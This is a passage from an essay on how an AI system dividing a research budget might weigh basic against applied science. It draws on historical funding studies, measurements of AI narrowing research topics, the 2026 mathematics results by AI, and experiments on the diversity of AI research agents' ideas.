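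In 1987 Richard Smith, an editor at the *British Medical Journal*, called the study "unscientific", partly because Comroe and Dripps hadn't explained how they chose the physicians or combined the votes. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for newborn intensive care and concluded that the published method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then started from recent papers on five advances, followed citations backwards, and kept the most cited 5% of papers at each step. About 17 years back, between 2% and 21% of the research was basic.

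That result also has problems. Grant and colleagues classified each paper by the journal it appeared in, and the largest group, around 40% of the papers, was "unknown". Grant later told the neuroscientist Dario Ringach, who wrote the Speaking of Research article, that he had come to think this measure was too crude. Grant and colleagues also looked back only seventeen years, so their study is a poor test of whether Comroe and Dripps were right about the longer run.

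A more serious weakness is that all four studies, like Flexner's stories, start from successes. Suppose 62 of 100 key papers are basic and 38 are applied. If 80% of all research at the time was basic, an applied paper was about two and a half times as likely as a basic one to become a key paper. If only 40% was basic, a basic paper was about two and a half times as likely. A funder needs to know which is true, but can't find out by tracing successes backwards. Hicks, Kroll and colleagues (2002), in *Quantitative Methods of Research Evaluation Used by the U.S. Federal Government*, add that these studies leave out dead ends and cover only a handful of innovations, which weren't chosen at random. They consider such studies more useful for advocacy than for general conclusions.

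### Following research forwards

A better method starts with the research and looks for its uses, so it also counts research that led to none. The economists Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat did this in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), using 27 years of NIH grants. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, but 30% produced an article that a later patent cited. How basic or applied a grant was had no systematic relationship to its chance of producing such an article.

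This finding weakens the case for the direct path, because a funder who had moved money from basic grants to applied ones would have had no reason to expect more patents. It doesn't support favouring basic grants either, since the two did about equally well. All of these scientists had persuaded a health agency to fund their work, so the finding compares basic and applied biomedicine and isn't evidence about fields like particle physics.

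Average success also differs from the value of the next grant, which someone dividing a budget needs to know. Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Li and Sampat came closer to measuring that value in *What If NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025), using reviewers' scores from past decades to identify the grants that a smaller NIH would probably have rejected. More than half of the small-molecule drugs approved in the United States since 2000 had a patent citing research from at least one such grant. Some of those drugs would have existed anyway, because a citation may acknowledge useful background rather than an essential step, but even the lowest-rated of the funded projects evidently had some use.

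The largest study of science as a whole is *The Dual Frontier* (2017), by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which covers 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. They measured the shortest chain of citations between each article and a patent. An article that a patent cites directly is at distance one, and an article cited by that article is at distance two. Among articles with at least one citation, 80% had a chain leading to a patent, and 61% of patents had a chain leading back to an article. The typical distance was two to four steps.

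The 80% figure is weaker evidence for undirected research than it sounds, because long chains of citations connect almost everything. If each article cites 30 others, a single article at distance one can lead to 30 at distance two, 900 at distance three and 27,000 at distance four. The invention would not have needed all 27,000. Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that the articles closest to patents had more influence within science. That fits Sarewitz's view that contact with practical problems is good for science, although talented scientists might simply be more likely to produce work that is both influential and close to patents.

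Other evidence concerns how long funders are willing to wait. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute, a charity, supports scientists for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The NIH grants had shorter cycles and more closely defined projects. The charity's scientists published 39% more articles and 96% more articles that ranked in the top 1% by citations, but they also had more flops.

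The institute may have been good at spotting people who were about to do well, and the comparison makes that less likely but can't rule it out. Citations also don't measure how many years of healthy life the research added. But the result suggests that an AI planner could lose some of the best work, even within medicine, if it judged every project after a year or two.

These studies give a health system good reason to fund biology that isn't tied to a particular treatment. They are much weaker evidence for funding fields with no connection to health. X-rays came from physics and are now essential in hospitals, but no study here shows how often spending on physics helps patients more than spending the same amount on cell biology.

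### Would an AI have the usual reason to underinvest?

Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) sets out economists' standard explanation for why companies spend too little on basic research. A company pays the full cost of its research but collects only part of the benefit, because other people can use the knowledge too. If a project costs 10 units and eventually brings society 30, of which the company can capture 6, the company will turn it down. Long delays and uncertain results further discourage companies from investing. Nelson's argument became one of the main justifications for public funding.

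A system that counts everyone's benefit would include all 30 units and approve the project, so Nelson's main reason for underinvestment wouldn't apply to it. But a system told to increase healthy years would count only the health benefits. If 6 of the 30 units were better health and the other 24 were cheaper energy, it would reject the project, just as the company did because it couldn't collect payment for every benefit.

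Nelson also noticed that companies with many different products have more reason to do basic research, because one of their businesses can probably use whatever they discover. A system told to improve human lives resembles such a company, since it can count a discovery about batteries or crops as a success, while one told to reduce deaths from malaria resembles a company with a single product. Broader instructions should lead to broader research, even if the system places no value on knowledge itself.

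### What holds up cures

Both sides tend to assume that more knowledge, or a more intelligent search for it, would produce better treatments. Javorsky's *AI vs Cancer* (2026) disputes the promise that superintelligent AI will cure cancer. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the complexity of biology, poor data and misaligned incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. Javorsky directs a programme at the institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, so the argument also supports the institute's policy, though that doesn't make it wrong.

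Time is one of the obstacles. People exposed to Covid-19 showed symptoms within days, so a vaccine trial could finish quickly, but a trial for cancer or Alzheimer's disease may have to follow patients for five or six years. If a new treatment needed 5 years of laboratory work and 10 years of trials, an AI that did the laboratory work ten times faster would only cut the total from 15 years to 10.5. Patients are also scarce, and software that can propose thousands of new molecules doesn't increase the number of volunteers with the right kind of tumour.

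Another obstacle is that laboratory success often doesn't carry over to people. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that more than 90% of the treatments that work against cancer in mice fail in humans. Financial incentives can block even treatments that work in people. For example, a new antibiotic may do well in trials but never reach patients, because doctors would keep it in reserve and the company would sell too little of it to pay for approval.

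The general picture has some support. Akst describes a study which found that US biomedical research grew over 50 years without a matching rise in new drugs or life expectancy. The cancer researcher Trey Ideker told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could "absolutely" make major progress against cancer within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it. Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with much of Javorsky's essay, especially its objection to the idea that technology will fix everything.

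Intelligence can still remove some of the delays Javorsky describes, though not all of them. A more capable system could find a chemical in the blood that showed within months whether a treatment was working, which would shorten trials. Javorsky herself hopes that AI will discover such markers. *Must AI cure cancer?* gives the optimists' case that AI could screen billions of molecules and avoid much of the costly trial and error in drug research.

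The argument partly supports spending the 100 units on trials, manufacturing and shared patient records, which are far from curiosity-driven research. An AI that reached this conclusion might fund less basic research than one that believed ideas were the main shortage. But the data Javorsky most wants often come from broad projects whose particular uses nobody knew at the start. UK Biobank has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years, and researchers now use its data to look for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that scientists around the world had been adding to the Protein Data Bank since it started in 1971.

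Cancer researchers have also complained that their field relies too much on the direct path. The Cancer Research Institute's *Noodling the Impact of AI on the Immunotherapy Landscape* (2026) describes a panel at a meeting that year, which discussed what happens when combinations of immune therapies fail. The field often responds with more drugs, combinations and trials, without finding out whether the first drug ever reached the immune system. The panel agreed that too little investment in the underlying biology was becoming the bottleneck. Researchers usually want more money for research, but the direct path could plausibly go wrong in this way, because each new trial looks closer to a cure than a study of why the last one failed.

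### From human funders to an AI planner

The historical record covers research that people chose. A very capable AI might have foreseen uses that they missed, perhaps including uses for research in some of the 41% of key articles that Comroe and Dripps classed as not clinically oriented. Researchers could test this by training a model only on literature published before 1990 and having it predict which NIH grants from 1990 would lead to useful patents. If it did much better than the grant reviewers had, an AI would need less undirected research than the historical record suggests.

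Some of the recorded delays might also shrink. Hindsight found that ideas moved from science into engineering largely through personal contact, so a discovery could sit unused because the right scientist and engineer hadn't met. An AI that read both literatures wouldn't depend on such a meeting, though it would still have to wait for clinical trials.

In all of these studies, governments and charities were funding a mixture of basic and applied work, and companies were drawing on a large stock of older knowledge. The studies are therefore reasonable evidence about moving a few units between basic and applied work. They can't show what would happen if a planner cut basic research to zero or gave it 80 of the 100 units, because no country in them tried either.

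None of these scientists depended on a single planner either. The Hindsight teams examined a sample of important scientific contributions from outside the recognised experts. They found that, typically, other specialists had disagreed with the approach and the scientist had left the group and found new money elsewhere. The report concluded that every field needs several sources of funding. Slamon's therapy likewise survived because the Army could pay for a project that NIH reviewers kept rejecting. If one AI system had controlled both budgets, Slamon would have had to persuade it to reverse its decision.

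## What has happened to the range of research since scientists adopted AI

Scientists have used AI methods since at least the 1980s, and people have chosen the questions in most of that work. AI may still have influenced their choices, because it makes some projects much easier than others. A chemist with measurements of 100,000 compounds can train a model on them, while a colleague studying a reaction that nobody has measured gets little help. If enough scientists moved to the easier projects, the range of research could shrink even if no funder or AI system decided that it should.

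### AI use in 41 million papers

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers. The version *Nature* accepted covers biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. They left out mathematics and computer science, where researchers develop AI methods themselves.

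The researchers trained a language model called BERT to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, starting with examples from eight AI journals and conferences. Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts judging each one. Against those labels, BERT had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the model found. It wrongly flagged a geoscience paper that contained the words "representing" and "deep" but had nothing to do with neural networks. BERT flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of those it checked.

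To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, found the centre of the group, and measured how far the most distant paper was from it:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper *i*, c is the centre, and KE stands for "knowledge extent". They repeated this 1,000 times, did the same for papers without AI, and found that the median knowledge extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The AI papers also had lower entropy, which means they were less evenly spread over the topics they covered.

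Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took 7.3 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others. Competition for a prize made Kitcher's selfish chemists spread out, but if AI really brings these career benefits, the largest rewards may now go to scientists who join the crowd.

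Hao and colleagues also measured engagement, meaning how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite each other. Suppose ten papers cite the same earlier paper. They form 45 pairs, and if one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers that cited AI research, which in this example would mean about seven pairs instead of nine. Some of the papers that did not cite each other were on very similar topics, so their authors may have done overlapping work without knowing it.

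The narrowing doesn't seem to come from the work each AI paper leads to, since the papers that cited an AI paper covered a range about 3.5% wider than those that cited a paper without AI. Scientists used AI more on some topics than others, and the availability of data was a major reason. The researchers found almost no connection between AI use and how much impact a topic already had or how much priority funders gave it.

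### Did AI cause the narrowing?

The 4.63% figure compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, rather than science before AI with science after it. It is a distance, so it doesn't mean that one topic in twenty has disappeared. Since AI papers were less than 1% of the total, science as a whole could have become broader over the same years.

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists, of whom 100 study genomes and have huge databases. If those 100 all start using AI and nobody changes topic, the field's AI papers will cover a much narrower range than its other papers, but the field will be as diverse as before. If 200 other scientists then leave their topics to study genomes with AI, the field will have narrowed. The AI papers would look narrow in both cases, so comparing them with the other papers can't show whether the field has narrowed.

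Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. They compared scientists with similar early careers and found that those who used AI still published more and received more citations. This makes it less likely that AI only attracted people who were already ahead. To show that AI narrowed the range of topics, researchers would need to follow the same scientists before and after they first used it, or study a field that suddenly gained a powerful tool, as structural biology did with AlphaFold.

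The measure has limits too. The knowledge extent of a sample depends on its most distant paper, so it can miss a large change in what most scientists study. Papers that use neural networks also share vocabulary and tend to cite the same technical work, which might place two of them closer together even when one is about tumours and the other about blood vessels. Most of the data also predates large language models. The results since 2023 look similar, but the researchers describe them as preliminary.

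AI's reliance on data is still a good reason to expect some narrowing. An AI system that funded whatever it could do most productively would favour fields with large datasets, and many of those datasets, including the one behind AlphaFold, exist only because someone paid for broad collection years earlier. A system that paid only for analysis would draw on existing data without adding to it. Hao and colleagues therefore want AI that helps scientists make new observations as well as process old ones. They also point out that crowding has benefits, since several teams working on one problem can check one another's results and may reach a practical solution sooner. A health system might value those benefits more than a wide range of topics.

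### When better AI makes scientists bolder

The narrowing of research may be temporary. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans models how scientists choose between novel and incremental projects when the people who use their results have AI.

In the model, questions lie along a line, like possible doses of a drug, and nearby questions tend to have similar answers. If doctors know what 10 mg and 50 mg do, they can guess the effect of 30 mg, but they will act on the guess only if they are confident enough. A scientist decides how far beyond existing knowledge to go, from an incremental test of 55 mg to a novel test of 100 mg. The scientist's reward depends on how much the discovery improves other people's decisions.

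Without AI, a discovery at distance *d* beyond the last known answer is worth

d − d²/6q

for distances up to 3q, where *q* is the amount of uncertainty that decision-makers can tolerate. The first term counts the questions between the old answer and the new one. The second subtracts what people lose because they still have to guess at the answers in between, and this loss grows quickly with distance.

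Gans then adds an AI tool that perfectly answers any question between two known points if the distance between them is within the tool's range. Beyond that range, the tool doesn't help. A discovery within range is therefore worth the full *d*, with nothing subtracted for guesswork. Suppose *q* is 10 and research costs almost nothing.

| Range of the AI tool | Distance the scientist chooses | Value of the discovery |
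|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |

The scientist ignores the weakest tool, because staying within its range would be worth only 10. When the tool's range is 20, the scientist does best by giving up some novelty so that people can use the AI on the result, which Gans calls "working to the AI". The tool makes the scientist bolder than before only when its range exceeds 30. If research is expensive enough, scientists skip the cautious stage and go from ignoring AI to doing bolder work.

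A shift to less novel research can be an improvement in this model. The cautious project in the table is worth 20, while the more novel one that the scientist would have chosen without AI is worth 15. Without AI, scientists tend to be more cautious than is best for society, because they aren't rewarded when their discoveries help later researchers. Gans shows that a sufficiently capable AI can correct this excess caution.

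AI can also make filling gaps in existing knowledge more attractive. Suppose two known answers are 36 apart and the tool's range is 20, so it can't handle the questions between them. A discovery at the midpoint creates two gaps of 18, and the tool can then answer every question in both. Gans credits the scientist with all 36. Subtracting the 14.4 that decision-makers could already gain by guessing still leaves 21.6, slightly more than the 20 from the best step beyond the frontier.

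The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found would fit the model's cautious stage, but it doesn't confirm the model. They studied scientists who used AI themselves, whereas in the model the people who apply the results have the AI. The model also has little bearing on basic research. In it, novelty means distance from what people already know, and a discovery has value only if it improves someone's decisions. A scientist in the model might test drug doses far from those already studied, but would have no reason to work out the age of the universe.

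Gans also assumes that AI can fill gaps in knowledge but can't extend it. That was a common view of language models in early 2025, but by late 2026 it no longer held in mathematics.

### How tests steer what AI is good at

Developers work hard to improve their models on whatever they can test, so tests, as well as data, may influence the range of research. Spelda and Stritecky argue in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* (2026) that public evaluations affect the direction of science in this way. Scientists contribute problems to a benchmark, a shared set of test questions. Developers then train models that do better on it, and scientists in the fields it covers get a more useful assistant. If a benchmark had 80 problems from mathematics and none from ecology, a student who wanted to work with AI would have one more reason to choose mathematics.

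Spelda and Stritecky think reviewers choosing problems for a benchmark need to check that each one is valid, meaning roughly that it tests what it is supposed to test. They think reviewers should also ask where the benchmark will steer the models, or science could drift towards a monoculture. They mainly recommend keeping scores on each benchmark hard to predict from scores on the others. If the models that do best at coding always do best on a new chemistry test too, the test gives developers little reason to change direction. A field ecology test on which the best coding models did badly would give developers something new to work on.

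A benchmark full of wrong answers would also produce unpredictable scores, so the rule works only if the benchmark is also checked for validity. The steering effect would be weaker if skills carried over between fields, for example if training on proofs made a model better at designing ecological surveys. But the pull of a clear target can be very strong, as it was in mathematics in 2026.

### What AI solved in mathematics

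Mathematics was an ideal target for AI companies because it has lists of famous open problems and software that can check proofs. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the start of AI's run of solutions to May, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations for fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model that solved it had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems by 21 September, less than four weeks after its training began.

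On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model, while Williams puts the number of results at 706. Of the 372, the model fully solved 63% and settled special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Even if all 4,000 attempts had cost $1,000 each, the total would have been $4 million. For a funder with a health goal, such low costs could matter more than any argument about curiosity, because a small chance of helping patients is easier to justify when the research costs little.

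Three more results followed on 26 October. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

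Nobody yet understands the proof well. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. One expert said in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the short outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Mathematicians are also working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, which may be easier to learn from.

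About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine. AI use doesn't seem to be confined to a few topics, since the October results came from most areas of mathematics. If each area counted as a field, the effective number of fields would be high. But a measure based on fields would miss another kind of narrowness, since in nearly all of these results the model was settling questions that people had already written down.

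### The Fields medallists and their critics

Three days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. One of them, Terence Tao, posted the full text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Tao had been optimistic about AI for years, and Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

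The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify the solution until it was fit for a textbook, and some of the ideas became tools that everyone used. Solutions were therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If companies mass-produce solutions, mathematicians may no longer have time to absorb the ideas, credit earlier work or train students on suitable problems. The medallists accept that AI could help people understand mathematics, but they consider the race to solve problems harmful.

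Tao had explained part of this reasoning in a March interview that Williams quotes. He said mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The November proof may contain such ideas, but Williams thinks it is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but declined to sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those who solve problems in order to understand. He thinks having both has been good for mathematics, and he didn't want to tell the problem-solvers, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. He has contacts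 at OpenAI and early access to some of its models, but the company has never paid him.

He shares the medallists' view that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He found that the same process always ends in a constant for higher powers. It didn't prove the theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he met it later at school.

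Gowers's group in Cambridge studied how humans find proofs, partly so that it could teach computers to do the same. Language models now find proofs without any of the group's insights, and he says that one of the main reasons for the project has disappeared. He still finds the question interesting and valuable, but a funder that had paid only for better theorem-proving software would have good reason to stop funding the work.

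Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) and expects their objections to age badly. He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, as when mathematicians began accepting computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so verified machine proofs give them more to build on. If interpreting such a proof takes a whole community, that may usefully force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding.

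Nguyen also calls understanding a luxury in some sense, and compares famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, which GPS now does for anyone. Nobody misses the old skill. The comparison works well for an engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true, but less well for someone who wants to know why. No single person understands the whole classification of finite simple groups, but people worked out its parts and could explain them to others, which nobody can yet do for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

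For a system that counts only healthy years, the important question is whether true statements are enough without human understanding. If a theorem helps to design a better scanner, patients benefit whether or not anyone understands the proof. But understanding also helps people think of the next question, and the medallists fear losing that ability. Whether AI can also think of those questions would matter a great deal to the system, but less to anyone who values understanding for its own sake.

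### Who chose the target?

In mathematics, mainly the companies, rather than their models, treated research as a means to a stated goal. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to solve, and a mathematician guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis. The companies wanted, among other things, to show what their models could do, and famous problems suited that purpose. None of this is evidence that a model choosing its own work would prefer solving problems to understanding them.

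However, others had set the target before the companies pursued it. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, points out that the Millennium Prizes have offered $1 million for each solution since 2000, with no rule against using computers, so the AI developers' response was hardly surprising. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich whose reply appeared alongside Nguyen's, makes a broader criticism. Universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers, and he thinks it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them.

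Both are right about the incentives, but rewarding people for solving famous problems worked reasonably well when only people could solve them. The solver usually had to understand the solution and could explain it to others. Prizes became a poor proxy for understanding and explanation once a solver could succeed without them. By Boge's distinction, the mathematicians' misalignment was inadvertent, because they had not needed to reward explanation separately. The companies' misalignment looks more conscious, at least by 26 October, when OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that still had to become scientific understanding.

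The models may have added to the problem. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether it is short or clear, so a search for any proof that passes could easily end in 17 million lines. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about attributes that an objective leaves out. But Alpöge tried to get a readable version and failed, so the obstacle may partly have been the models' lack of ability rather than a missing instruction.

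It is also too early to say that mathematics has suffered a loss comparable to the closing of a physics department. The declaration contains no evidence that funders have cut slower, more conceptual work. The medallists are warning about what might happen. Some mathematicians have begun to protect understanding directly. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of a paper they understand and how much of it AI wrote.

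The medallists believe that the people who control AI will largely determine whether it helps or harms mathematics. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) objects that they give no argument for this. He expects AI to bring his own field enormous benefits that economists mostly can't foresee. OpenAI's conduct gives the medallists some support. For its three results of 26 October, the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to make sense of the results, and it followed their advice on how to release the work. Even so, it started with finished solutions and left people to do most of the work of understanding them afterwards.

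## What AI research agents choose when left to choose

People chose the targets for most of the mathematical results of 2026, so those results are poor evidence about what a model would choose for itself. Other experiments have left more of the choice to models, but none gave a system both a broad goal, such as improving human lives, and a budget to divide among fields. People usually set the field and often the topic, and the models chose hypotheses, problems or experiments within it. These smaller choices can still reveal habits that would affect how a system divides its 100 units, such as staying close to existing work or avoiding ideas that might fail.

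### Hypotheses for other people's puzzles

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found heavy duplication among 4,000 research ideas written by a language model. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 26 models. The researchers used software to extract the scientific puzzle, the facts around it and the original hypotheses from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave the models only the puzzle and the facts, and had them propose as many hypotheses as the paper contained. They then asked the scientists who wrote the papers to rate five of the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. 6,749 scientists took part.

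Nineteen of the models answered directly, and their hypotheses for the same paper tended to be alike. The other seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Their hypotheses varied more, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between them and the human authors' hypotheses. Model size did not fully explain the reasoning models' greater diversity.

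All 26 models also rarely proposed a null hypothesis, meaning here a prediction that an expected effect is absent, for example that a popular supplement does nothing for memory. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null, none of the models did. The gap remained when the models were given more of the paper, and even research agents that could search the web rarely proposed nulls. A health system would need such hypotheses, because an early test showing that a treatment does nothing frees money for other treatments.

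The scientists were biased too, preferring hypotheses that resembled their earlier work. A higher rating for probability raised their willingness to pursue an idea about two and a half times as much as a higher rating for novelty did. If scientists pursue only the familiar suggestions, research could narrow even when models offer varied ones. This could help explain the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found among papers that used AI.

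An AI system might judge research proposals poorly. When Bao and colleagues asked language models to rate hypotheses, the scores bunched in the upper middle of the scale, while experts marked weak ideas harshly. The AI judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than those written by researchers. On a nine-point scale, one judge gave the AI-written hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty, compared with 4.36 for the human ones. The experts' ratings did not support that preference. A funder that used such a judge to screen proposals from other models would probably approve too many and overestimate their originality.

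The participants knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings, though it can't have affected the counts of null hypotheses. A bigger limitation is that each model proposed answers to a puzzle a scientist had already chosen. A model that gave varied answers could still choose much the same questions as every other model.

### How far research ideas range

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, let models choose the question as well as the method. For each idea, they gave an agent five related papers from one of 155 research areas, which ranged from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Most of the agents could also search for more papers. The instructions strongly encouraged originality, and one system's prompt asked for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Five agent designs, each paired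 with five language models, produced 219,655 usable ideas.

Tang and Yang placed each idea in a space of meanings, as Hao and colleagues did with papers. They calculated the cosine distance between every pair of ideas in an area. This distance is 0 if the two ideas lie in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. The area's exploration breadth is the average distance over all pairs. For example, three ideas with distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 between them would have a breadth of 0.4.

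The AI ideas covered a range about 7.5% narrower than human papers from the same areas, with an average breadth of 0.554 compared with 0.599.

| Model | Breadth of AI ideas | Breadth of human papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.518 | 0.585 | −11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.545 | 0.599 | −9% |
| Hermes-4-14B | 0.553 | 0.599 | −8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.562 | 0.599 | −6% |
| Qwen3-35B | 0.572 | 0.599 | −5% |

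The ideas were less varied than human papers in 11 of the 12 broad fields, with mathematics the exception. Using several models helped only a little. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes about a third of the gap with human papers. A funder that bought systems from five companies would therefore get less variety than it might expect.

The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers. Their average distance from the centre of those papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. The distance was 0.265 when a model answered once and 0.382 with Agent Laboratory, a system in which several agents discuss and revise a proposal. Only Agent Laboratory's prompt asked for ideas unlike anything seen before, so either the discussion or the prompt's wording could explain the difference.

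Part of the narrowing may come from how Tang and Yang set up the comparison. An idea that draws on five papers will often lie between them, so a set of such ideas would look more concentrated than the papers even if the models had no preference for familiar topics. A later human paper might also cite one of the five only in passing, which would make human follow-up work look more adventurous than it was. The comparison between agent designs is more reliable because all the agents started from the same kind of material.

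Bisht and colleagues found similar convergence in their "hypothesis hivemind" experiment. They asked 12 leading models from four providers to write hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the models produced similar ones even when the tasks were open-ended. The researchers worry that in battery research, models will keep suggesting familiar families of electrolyte and neglect unusual chemistries.

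These results seem to conflict with Bao and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were as varied as human authors. But explaining a given observation is a narrower task than deciding what to study next, and the studies used different models and measures. Deciding what to study next is the more relevant test for a system with a research budget.

### A society of 936 agents

A single idea can't show whether an agent would abandon a failing project or learn from its colleagues. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues studied both questions in an experiment they reported in November 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies,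 mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. They also exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had created.

The agents were willing to report failure. They reported support for their main hypothesis in only 22.6% of the studies, and once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited both equally often. But they often misinterpreted null results. In 68% of 552 abstracts with such results, they treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof of no effect. A small drug trial can miss a real benefit, so a health system that reasoned this way could abandon treatments that worked.

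The largest line of research was continual learning, which tries to let a model learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 main studies of it with 166 human papers from major conferences. They found that 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, test, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. The agents usually diagnosed a problem in a test they had built and then stopped. Only 11% of their studies proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 76% of the human papers.

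That comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because conferences select papers partly for new contributions and nobody had selected the agents' studies in a similar way. In a fairer comparison with 202 human preprints, two Gemini models rated the agents' papers about 2 points higher for experimental rigour on a 10-point scale, but 0.39 points lower for novelty. Human experts might have found a larger novelty gap, because AI judges overrated the novelty of AI-written hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' study.

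The researchers also ran controlled trials that showed agents one another's scores. The agents crowded around an early leader instead of exploring, much as Kitcher's chemists all chose X-rays. This is a problem for anyone who plans to get a diverse agenda by running many copies of a model, because copies that can all see which project is ahead may abandon the others too soon.

### Swarms told to make progress

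Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, gave agents more freedom in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They described a topic or a whole field and supplied papers, software and a computer, but no scientific ideas. They told the agents to make substantial, original and correct contributions, to aim for important and useful results rather than a large number, and to continue until someone stopped them. Most of the work used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and some earlier results came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

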